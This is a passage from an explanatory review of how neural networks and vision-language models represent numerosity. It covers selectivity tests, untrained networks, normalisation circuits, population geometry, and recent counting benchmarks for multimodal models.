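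Zhang and Wu also applied the rule to an untrained network with random weights. With the original 336 images, 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and their average responses looked like those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu consider this result absurd and think it discredits the method.

Their objection counts against the claim that 9.6% of the units responded only to number. Some units may still have responded mainly to number, because a unit with a huge effect of number and a tiny effect of the stimulus set would also fail the test. None of DeWind's 20 adults would pass a comparable test, though most judged by number more than by anything else. Reporting the size of both effects for each unit would be more informative.

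Units can meet the rule even when tested with many images. Zhang and Wu trained another copy of the network to name the number of items in dot displays, and 68.4% of its units passed. With 100 images per combination, about 60% still did. But when item sizes varied by 50% more than in training, the share fell to zero at 100 images. Those units ignored size only within the range of sizes used in training, so a claim that a unit is independent of size needs to specify the range.

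In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama considered whether number-selective units had disappeared because dot displays look so unlike photographs. They trained and tested networks on computer-generated pictures of everyday things such as bottles and doughnuts, with 16,000 test images. Only 0.39% of units were number-selective in a network trained to recognise objects, and 0.05% in one trained to identify number.

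The network with the fewest number-selective units could identify number, to some extent even for kinds of object it had not seen before. The object-trained network did this poorly. Brandes and colleagues conclude that number is probably carried by patterns of activity across many units. They also cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, in which researchers could read number from an object-trained network more accurately when they left out the number-selective units. If so, the share of selective units is a poor guide to how well a network represents number.

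### Selectivity without training

Like Zhang and Wu, the team behind *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found units tuned to number in an untrained network, in this case AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose weights they had shuffled. The team published the full study in 2021, with Gwangsu Kim as first author. They treated the result as a discovery about where the number sense might come from. Monkeys without number training have number neurons, and an untrained network might explain how such neurons could arise without learning.

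KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an account from the team's university, also describes how tuning to number arises. Some units in earlier layers become steadily more active as number rises, and others become less active. If a later unit sums one response that rises quickly and then levels off and another that falls slowly at first, the total is highest at an intermediate number. Random connections will produce many such combinations.

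In the trained network of Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, only 0.5% of final-layer units had responses that rose or fell steadily enough to meet their definition, and silencing these units left the share of tuned units about the same. The two teams' networks may produce the same kind of tuning in different ways. The teams' definitions also differ, and a unit can contribute a gentle slope even if its response is not close to a straight line.

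Random weights don't remove all of a network's structure. Each unit in an untrained network still receives input from a small patch of the image, and later units still combine those patches, so more items will usually produce a different pattern of activity. Zhang and Wu, however, assume in their argument from absurdity that an untrained network should not carry information about number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* cites the trained and untrained results together as evidence that the number sense comes from mechanisms built into the visual system.

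That supports the claim that untrained networks are sensitive to number, but not that this sensitivity is independent of other attributes. Kim's team reported that the units supported comparisons of number even when area or dot size conflicted with number. However, in Zhang and Wu's untrained network, the share of selective units also fell to almost zero as images were added. Zorzi and Testolin's results suggest that number can be read from such a network's activity but is hard to separate from other attributes until the network learns from images. They trained a readout on the activity of their random units to compare numbers in the ratio 1:2. It was right 99% of the time when area, contour length and item size agreed with number, and 65% when they disagreed. After the network had learned from images, the figures were 97% and 96%.

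### How a circuit can follow number without finding objects

A circuit can estimate the number of dots without identifying individual dots. According to Zorzi and Testolin, small filters in Stoianov and Zorzi's network responded to local contrast, and units in the next layer added up the responses of many filters and corrected the sum using a signal for total area.

Fine filters respond mostly at edges, so their summed response to an image of dots grows with the dots' total perimeter, *P*. Coarse filters respond to broader patches, so their response depends more on total area, *A*. For *n* identical circles, *n* = *P*²/(4π*A*), so a circuit that combined the two signals in this way would follow number. Steven Dakin and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people judge number and density from contrast at fine and coarse scales. Jacob Paul, Ben Harvey and colleagues reported in 2022 that an image's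 contrast energy, summed over all scales, follows number closely and depends little on the size or spacing of the items.

Joonkoo Park and David Huber described another simple circuit in 2022, one that needs no training. Filters of several sizes compare the centre of a patch with its surround, and the circuit then scales down each filter's output according to the activity around it. This step, called divisive normalisation, made the circuit's total response depend mainly on number, with little effect of size or spacing.

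A simplified version shows why. Let *S* be the total response of the filters around one dot, and suppose normalisation turns it into

*S* / (1 + *S*)

A small dot with *S* = 10 then contributes 0.91. A larger dot with *S* = 20 contributes 0.95, only 5% more, although its *S* is twice as large. Each dot therefore adds nearly the same amount, like one of Gallistel's cups. When all the dots are present at once, the circuit processes them together, so unlike the accumulator, it doesn't need a record of which ones it has already counted.

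Two small dots far apart produce a combined response of 1.82, but two close enough to share the same surroundings produce 20/21, or about 0.95. Crowded dots should therefore seem fewer. Nineteen of DeWind's 20 adults saw widely spaced dots as more numerous, so the circuit departs from strict independence in the same direction as people do.

These models complicate the dispute about honeybees, in which MaBouDi and colleagues treated spatial frequency as an alternative to number. If brains compute number from contrast at different scales, spatial frequency is part of the mechanism. But experiments can still distinguish a bee that follows one frequency cue from a circuit that corrects for size and spacing. The bees followed edge length and spatial frequency when these conflicted with number.

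Such a circuit does not represent objects, which limits what it can explain. For example, contrast alone is unlikely to explain the dumbbell effect, because a small break in each connecting line weakens the effect but hardly changes the contrast in the image. A single striped shirt also has more edges than several plain ones. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* found that, in a network trained on photographs, the joint activity of groups of units carried information about number in real-world scenes, and that this depended on training. The paper suggests that training helps because the network has to separate objects from their background.

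### Number and proportion across a whole population

If a network represents number across many units, testing the units one at a time can miss it. Suppose one unit's activity is *N* + *Q* and another's is *N* − *Q*, where *N* is number and *Q* is some other quantity. Both units respond to *Q*, so neither would count as number-selective. But the sum of their activities is 2*N*, whatever *Q* is, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2*Q*, so the pair represents the two quantities separately.

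Cho and colleagues looked for this kind of separation between number and proportion. They made 18,000 images of black and white dots, with 1 to 30 dots in total and every possible mixture of the two colours. Proportion was the share of dots that were white. Separate sets of images controlled dot size, total area and the space the dots covered.

They recorded the activity of 43,264 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where Kim's team had found selective units. A pattern of activity across these units is a point in a space with 43,264 dimensions. The analysis had four steps.

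1. For each number, average the patterns over all proportions. This gives 30 average patterns.
2. Find the direction in which these 30 patterns differ most. This is the number direction.
3. Do the same for seven levels of proportion, averaging over number, and keep the two main directions. Together they form the proportion plane.
4. Measure the angle between the number direction and the proportion plane.

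When the angle between the number direction and the proportion plane is 0°, the number direction lies within the plane, so any change along it also changes the representation of proportion. At 90°, activity can change with number without changing in the proportion plane. DeWind's comparison of a person's weights with the directions for area or perimeter uses the same idea in a three-dimensional space.

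The second measure is overlap. The network responds somewhat differently to different images with the same number and proportion, so each combination produces a cloud of points. Cho and colleagues calculated how much each pair of clouds overlaps, from 0 for completely separate clouds to 1 for identical ones, and averaged the results over all pairs. Two quantities could have very different directions and still be hard to read from the network's responses if the clouds are large.

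They compared AlexNet with random weights to AlexNet trained to classify photographs. For the comparisons in the table, they fitted a simple linear readout to the units' activity. In the conflict trials for proportion, the image with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots, for example 4 out of 6 against 10 out of 20.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
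| Angle between number and proportion | 5.8° | 31.6° |
| Overlap | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Higher proportion, white-dot count agrees | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Higher proportion, white-dot count conflicts | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| Larger number, proportion agrees | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Larger number, proportion conflicts | 58.4% | 68.1% |

The share of selective units fell slightly with training, while number and proportion became easier to separate. The angle grew and the overlap shrank in all 12 kinds of network that Cho and colleagues tested. The angle increased from 1.7° to 39.8° in one network, but only from 18.1° to 18.8° in another. They had only one trained copy of most kinds.

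After training, the angle between AlexNet's number direction and the proportion plane was 31.6°, still far from 90°. The squared cosine of this angle gives the share of the number direction that lies within the plane. Training reduced that share from 99% to 73%, so number and proportion were still more mixed than separate.

The readout results also differ between proportion and number. Training improved judgements of proportion mostly when the white-dot count was misleading, as one would expect if it had separated the two quantities. Judgements of number improved by about as much whether or not proportion agreed, and conflict hadn't made them less accurate in the untrained network. For number, AlexNet seems to have become more accurate in general, not more resistant to a misleading proportion.

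Cho and colleagues tested the separate effects of the angle and the overlap by altering the recorded activity of trained networks, without changing the images or the weights. More overlap made number and proportion harder to read from the activity. Changing the angle by up to 15° had little effect on accuracy. But when they erased all variation in the directions that represent one quantity, a fixed readout of the other worsened more at smaller angles. Erasing the proportion plane increased the average error in reading number by 3.2 in the untrained AlexNet and by 2.0 in the trained one.

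A readout can therefore be accurate while depending heavily on activity that also represents something else, and testing accuracy alone would miss this. The link between angle and damage is partly geometric, since erasing one direction must also remove most of any direction close to it. The link also isn't evidence that the network itself uses number for anything, because the researchers fitted the readouts using correct numbers that they supplied.

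Angle and overlap measure independence by degree, whereas a count of selective units depends on whether each unit passes or fails a test. A unit passes this older test only if an analysis finds no effect of the stimulus set, so the result depends on the number of images. More images make an estimate of an angle more precise but don't systematically push it towards zero. Angle and overlap can also detect independence across the population when no single unit shows it, as may be the case in the number-trained network of Brandes and colleagues.

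Proportion isn't one of the attributes that critics of the number sense usually worry about. A network could represent number separately from proportion but not from area. Cho and colleagues checked that the effect of training held within each set of controlled images, and that a readout of number remained more accurate in trained networks when total area fell as number rose. But the angles they report are all between counts and proportions. The same method could measure the angle between number and total area or perimeter, which would be closer to the original question.

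Natural images were not necessary, despite the paper's title. AlexNet reached an angle of 58.3° after learning from computer-generated patterns without labels. Training on photographs with labels shuffled so that the categories made no sense left the angle at 1.8°, below the untrained level. Training on pure visual noise left it at 1.6°.

The noise-trained network had the highest score of all the AlexNets, 72.5% correct, on the proportion trials in which the white-dot count was misleading, but it scored only 52.3% when the count agreed with proportion. Cho and colleagues can't explain why it did best on the misleading trials. A direct readout of its activity identified number or proportion no better than giving the same answer every time. On the misleading trials alone, this network would have seemed to have the most independent representation.

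## Whether networks and vision-language models judge by number

In these experiments, an animal chooses between two displays, and the experimenter infers what guided the choice. Several teams have given networks similar choices, and others have asked vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, how many items an image contains.

### People and networks on one task

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, 40 students and 144 networks chose which of two images had more dots. Each image had 7 to 28 dots, and number, size and spacing varied independently, as in DeWind's design. The students saw each pair for a quarter of a second and were right 83% of the time on average.

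The networks learned in two stages. In the first, each network learned to reproduce single images of 5 to 32 dots, with no information about how many there were. The researchers then added a simple readout, which received the network's activity for two images and learned from correct answers to pick the one with more dots. Training the readout left the rest of the network unchanged. The researchers ran this second stage both after the network's first pass through the images and after its 200th.

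The table gives the angles from DeWind's method of comparing weights with attributes, where a smaller angle means a better match.

| Who chose | Angle to number | Angle to total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

After one pass, total perimeter described the networks' choices best, so they failed the dominance standard. After 200 passes they met it, and their choices were closer to pure number than the students' were. Size and spacing still had a significant effect on every network. Five students seemed unbiased, but the test of the networks was more sensitive because it used 15,200 pairs of images, compared with 300 for the students.

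In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, an earlier version of the paper, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) report that the networks' Weber fraction fell from 0.32 after one training pass to 0.22 after 200, similar to the improvement during childhood. They acknowledge that the two points in training are arbitrary. Between age four and adulthood, people come to rely more on number and less on size and spacing, as the networks did during training. Some psychologists think children improve because they learn to ignore irrelevant attributes. In the networks, the readout had the same training at both points, so the improvement must have come from the activity it received.

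The researchers believe their results reconcile the two main theories of how people judge number. Number influenced the choices most, as the number sense theory predicts, but other attributes also biased them, as the rival theory predicts. Both effects arose in a general-purpose network with no part reserved for number. The researchers think the network may process number alongside the other attributes without constructing it from them.

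This weakens an argument on each side, because choices that mostly follow number don't require a dedicated number system, and a bias from dot size doesn't mean that number is missing. But the theories disagree about whether the brain works out number from attributes such as area and density, and a network could produce the same weights whether or not it does so.

The readout also learned from correct answers about number. Its choices are evidence that the network's activity contained usable information about number, but not that the network would have relied on number if area had predicted the correct answer equally well. Ferrigno and colleagues gave their monkeys that choice between number and area.

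In another analysis, the researchers left out the readout and measured how much the activity of the best-performing kind of network differed between types of display. They then compared these differences with the differences in each attribute, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. After one pass, convex hull scored 0.69, total perimeter 0.52 and number 0.51. After 200 passes, number and total perimeter both scored 0.33 and convex hull 0.30. Number rose from third place to joint first only because the other scores fell further. Total perimeter was as prominent as number in the activity, although the readout could learn to favour number.

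### How experience and capacity matter

Testolin, Zou and McClelland (2020), in *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks*, followed networks from before any training. A readout decided whether an image contained more than a standard number of items, either 8 or 16. The researchers summarised its precision as a Weber fraction *w*, which here means the noise in the estimate on a logarithmic scale. For *n* items and a standard of *m*,

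Probability of answering "more" = Φ(ln(*n*/*m*) / *w*)

With random weights, *w* was about 1.6, close to the researchers' estimate of 1.5 for newborns. A network with a *w* of 1.6 would be right about 67% of the time when shown 16 items and asked whether there are more than 8. Training reduced *w* to between 0.2 and 0.4, and at 0.4 the network would be right about 96% of the time.

The researchers used three training sets. In the first, number and total area varied independently and every number from 1 to 32 was equally common. The second came from photographs in which the researchers had replaced each object with a white rectangle, and small numbers were much more common than large ones. The third used ellipses, with each number *n* appearing in proportion to 1/*n*². With all three sets, precision rose quickly at first and then slowly, and it ended slightly higher with the first set.

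A network therefore doesn't need carefully balanced images to become sensitive to number, though they seem to help. The network's errors also followed Weber's law when all numbers were equally common in training, which suggests that the law doesn't depend on small numbers being more common in everyday experience. Upadhyay and Varma report ratio effects in networks trained only to classify images (*CNN models' sensitivity to numerosity concepts*).

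These findings concern precision, which could also improve in a network that judged by another attribute. Testolin and colleagues controlled mainly for total area. They suggest that a network with random weights may do the task by responding to attributes that vary with number, such as density, which would fit Zorzi and Testolin's results with an untrained network.

In D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, the researchers varied how much information a network could keep about each image. Their networks compressed images of 1 to 50 black squares into 256 values and rebuilt the images from them. Training minimised

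reconstruction error + β|*R* − *C*|

where *R* is roughly the amount of information in the compressed version, *C* is the target the researchers set, and β controls how strictly the network must meet it. They set 14 targets from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For comparison, they estimated that the position and size of one square take 13.18 nats to record. Fifty squares then need 50 × 13.18 − ln(50!), or about 511 nats. The subtraction is there because the order in which one lists the squares doesn't matter.

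The average error in estimating number fell from 5.1 squares at a capacity of 50 nats to 1.7 at 5,000 nats, and the Weber fraction fell from 0.39 to 0.11. D'Amato and colleagues also gave the networks the image pairs from the experiment with the 40 students. Networks with more capacity gave number more weight and were less biased by dot size, but the bias from spacing hardly changed with capacity. The weights of networks with 300 to 1,000 nats covered the range of the students' weights.

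This adds a possible cause for the biases. A system that must compress an image heavily may lose the detail it needs to separate number from size, so people with less capacity might be more biased by size. But nobody measured the students' capacity, and other kinds of noise might produce the same pattern.

The average size of the squares in a training image was also a clue to their number. Total area was about the same in every image, so the average area of a square fell in proportion as the number rose. A network could have encoded average size, and the readout would have recovered number from it. D'Amato and colleagues tested this with images in which all the squares were the same size, from 4 to 20 pixels wide. The 5,000-nat network's average error was still only 1.8 to 2.7 squares, so average size can't explain its success.

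### Learning from changes to a set

Gallistel's second condition for a concept of number is that a brain performs operations on numerosities. Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, built a network that learns from such operations. It received images of a scene before and after one of three actions. "Put" added an object, "take" removed one, and "shake" moved the objects around. The network learned to identify the action in scenes of at most three objects, without being given the number of objects.

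The network reduced each image to two values, which Kondapaneni and Perona plotted as a point. The points lay along a line in order of number, even for new images with up to 30 objects. Images with 0 to 6 objects formed separate clusters, while those with more objects overlapped. The researchers used the distance between the clusters for 0 and 1 as a unit to convert an image's position into an estimate of how many objects it contained. The estimates were within 10–15% of the true number, and slightly too low for large numbers, as people's tend to be.

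The actions may explain why number emerged. Shaking rearranges the objects without changing how many there are, while putting and taking change the number by one. A network that must tell these actions apart benefits from registering number and ignoring arrangement. The objects also varied in size and contrast. In close comparisons, such as 16 objects with 18, the researchers found no large, systematic effect of brightness, total area or the area of the region containing the objects. They don't mention total perimeter.

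However, recognising that someone has added an object differs from adding two numbers. Kondapaneni and Perona suggest that the links between neighbouring clusters could support addition and subtraction, but they didn't test this. The network's ordering of numbers extended to larger sets, but it became worse at identifying the actions it had learned once a scene held more than three objects. By Gallistel's second condition, these results are evidence of ordering only.

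### New numbers, sizes and shapes

Kondapaneni and Perona's network generalized from 3 objects to 30 without further training, but all the objects were squares. In 2019 Wu, Zhang and Shu reported that their networks could learn to name small numbers of items but failed when the items looked different from those in training.

D'Amato and colleagues had more success with new sizes, new spacing, and dots in place of squares. They left the network unchanged but trained a new readout for each set of images. Gallistel's test requires immediate transfer, which a newly trained readout can't demonstrate. The results do show that the network's activity contains information about number in unfamiliar displays, but not whether a single readout would work for both old and new displays. The 50-nat network failed with very small squares even with a new readout.

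In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could count more objects than its training images contained. In such a model, a vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these together with the words of the question. Pang and colleagues built a small model and trained it to count black stones on a Go board and characters in text. The text examples went up to 99 characters, but the training boards had at most 49 black stones. The model gave the right number for every board with up to 49 black stones but for none with 50 to 99, often answering 49 instead.

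The same model could compare numbers that it couldn't name. When it had to decide whether a board and a row of text contained the same number, it was right on more than 70% of trials with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to chance above 100 stones. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents large quantities but can't connect them with number words.

Part of the researchers' evidence comes from a detector that they trained to tell, from the activity for each patch, whether the patch held a black stone. They added up the detections themselves and got the correct total for boards with up to 120 stones. This shows that the encoder preserves where the stones are, as a photograph of the board would, but not that the model adds them up. A second test is more convincing. When the researchers blanked out the activity for a few stones, the model's answer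 fell by exactly that many, so each stone added one to the answer, like a cup in Gallistel's accumulator. This test covered only the numbers on which the model had trained.

The experiment doesn't separate number from area. White distractor stones made the total area of all the stones a poor guide to the number of black ones. But the black stones were all the same size, so their total area was proportional to their number. The model could have learned how much black area goes with each number word and each length of text.

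### Six kinds of display

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled more attributes. They made 10,800 images of apples, butterflies or human figures, using six kinds of display and 12 different numbers of items (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100). Seven openly available models chose the number from a list, so guessing would score about 8%. The best model, Qwen3VL-8B, scored 84%, and the worst, InternVL3-1B, scored 16%. The table gives averages for the four stronger models and the three weaker ones.

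| Display | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, each item 50 by 50 pixels | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Total area equal for all numbers | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Perimeter of convex hull roughly equal | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Plain coloured silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

Accuracy varied far more between models than between kinds of display. Controlling area or convex hull lowered accuracy only a little, so at first sight the models' answers seem fairly independent of both.

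The area control is less informative than it looks. Fu and colleagues fixed total area at 250,000 square pixels, the area of 100 baseline items, so the items were larger than in the baseline whenever there were fewer than 100. Larger items are probably easier to make out, which may be why the weaker models improved by 12 percentage points. Accuracy also doesn't reveal the direction of a bias, so a model that gave higher answers for larger items could be right equally often in both conditions.

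The stronger models averaged 95% for 1 to 4 items, 86% for 5 to 18, and 52% for 29 to 100, where their answers tended to be too low. The largest numbers on the list are far apart, so a good estimate is enough to choose correctly among them. An unbiased estimator with noise of about 20% would get roughly 74% right on the four largest, which is better than the stronger models did.

To find where the errors arise, Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer and tested how well it could recover the number. It did well from early in the vision encoder, in both strong and weak models. In the later language-model layers, the stronger models kept this information to the end, while the weaker ones lost much of it. The models therefore differ mainly in how they get from the encoded image to an answer. Fu and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational, because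 they didn't alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

In the early layers, the classifier may also have detected total area rather than number. It learned from the coloured dots, which had the same areas as the baseline items, so 100 dots covered 100 times as much of the image as one. If it recovered total area from the vision encoder, a weak model's vision encoder might never have represented number, and the failure would begin earlier than the probing suggests. Training the classifier on the baseline displays and testing it on those with equal total area would help to settle this.

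### Estimating, counting and running code

The best vision-language models now succeed well beyond the limit of about five objects given in earlier reports. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on displays of up to 60 dots, and two of them on up to 200. They measured the largest number of dots that each model could report exactly about 80% of the time. This limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error were wide for several models.

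Photographs are harder, and the best model in the same study gave the exact number only 52% of the time when they showed 8 to 80 objects. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used scenes with mirrors and glass, in which a cat and its reflection are two appearances of one animal. Even when asked only how many appearances were visible, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 2.7 on average and GPT-6 Astra by 3.0, compared with 0.04 for people. The best model answered every question about a scene correctly in 13% of cases, compared with 96% for people. These models often divide a scene wrongly, which matters because, as Clarke and Beck argue, a scene has a number only relative to a way of dividing it up.

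A model can reach a correct answer in several ways, and not all of them bear on number sense. Jia and colleagues asked for only a number, but many of the models reason in hidden text before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 480 hidden tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and 3,146 for displays of 150 dots, so its limit of 150 is not the limit of an immediate estimate. Turning reasoning off lowered the limit from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers couldn't turn it off for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

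Reasoning can affect approximate judgements too. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people and models estimated the proportion of black squares in an image. Two older models that reason before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, came closer to the people's estimates than three models that do not reason first.

A model that reasons in writing doesn't always count either. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to think step by step about displays of 80 or more dots, it tallied them row by row in 6 of 30 replies, and all 6 answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the display into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, and only 8 of those answers were exact.

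The researchers also let models place numbered tags on the image, and judged the results by the counting principles in Gelman and Gallistel's 1978 book. Gemini 3.7 Flash did well. When the researchers secretly removed a tag, it replaced it in 84% of runs, and its answer usually matched the number of tags on display, which suggests that it counted the tags rather than placing them to fit an estimate. When it tagged the dots in opposite orders, it gave the same number on 86% of displays, about as often as when it repeated one order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same number on only 44% of displays when it used opposite orders, compared with 65% when it repeated an order.

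Most models were no more accurate on dots with tagging, and several were less accurate. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), models that directly gave a number for photographs had a smaller average error than image generators that marked each object first, but the models that answered directly occasionally made much larger errors in crowded scenes.

A model can also write a program to do the counting. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models to count structures in diagrams, such as the possible paths between two corners of a grid. When counting in written reasoning, most Gemini models read small diagrams correctly but miscounted. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received an exact description of a large grid and wrote a program, it was right in 57 of 60 cases. When it had to read the grid from an image, most of its errors came from missing lines. So when a model counts with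 a program, a wrong total may come from misreading the image, and the precision of a correct total comes from the program.

The best evidence about a model's number sense is the answer it gives without reasoning, because this is the closest equivalent to testing people when they can't count in words. Tallies and tags are evidence about whether a model can follow a counting procedure. An exact tally in text is also unlike the noisy, wordless counting that Gallistel proposed. A program that adds one for each detected dot works the same way as the camera with a register.

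Even an immediate answer has to meet the independence criterion. In Jia and colleagues' main displays, the dots were all one size, so total area rose with number, as it did for the mosquitofish in training. DeWind's displays would vary number and total area independently. If the model's reasoning were turned off, researchers could then estimate from its errors how much its answers depend on number, size and spacing. A model that reasons could count every dot correctly and so show no bias, even if its immediate estimate would have been biased.
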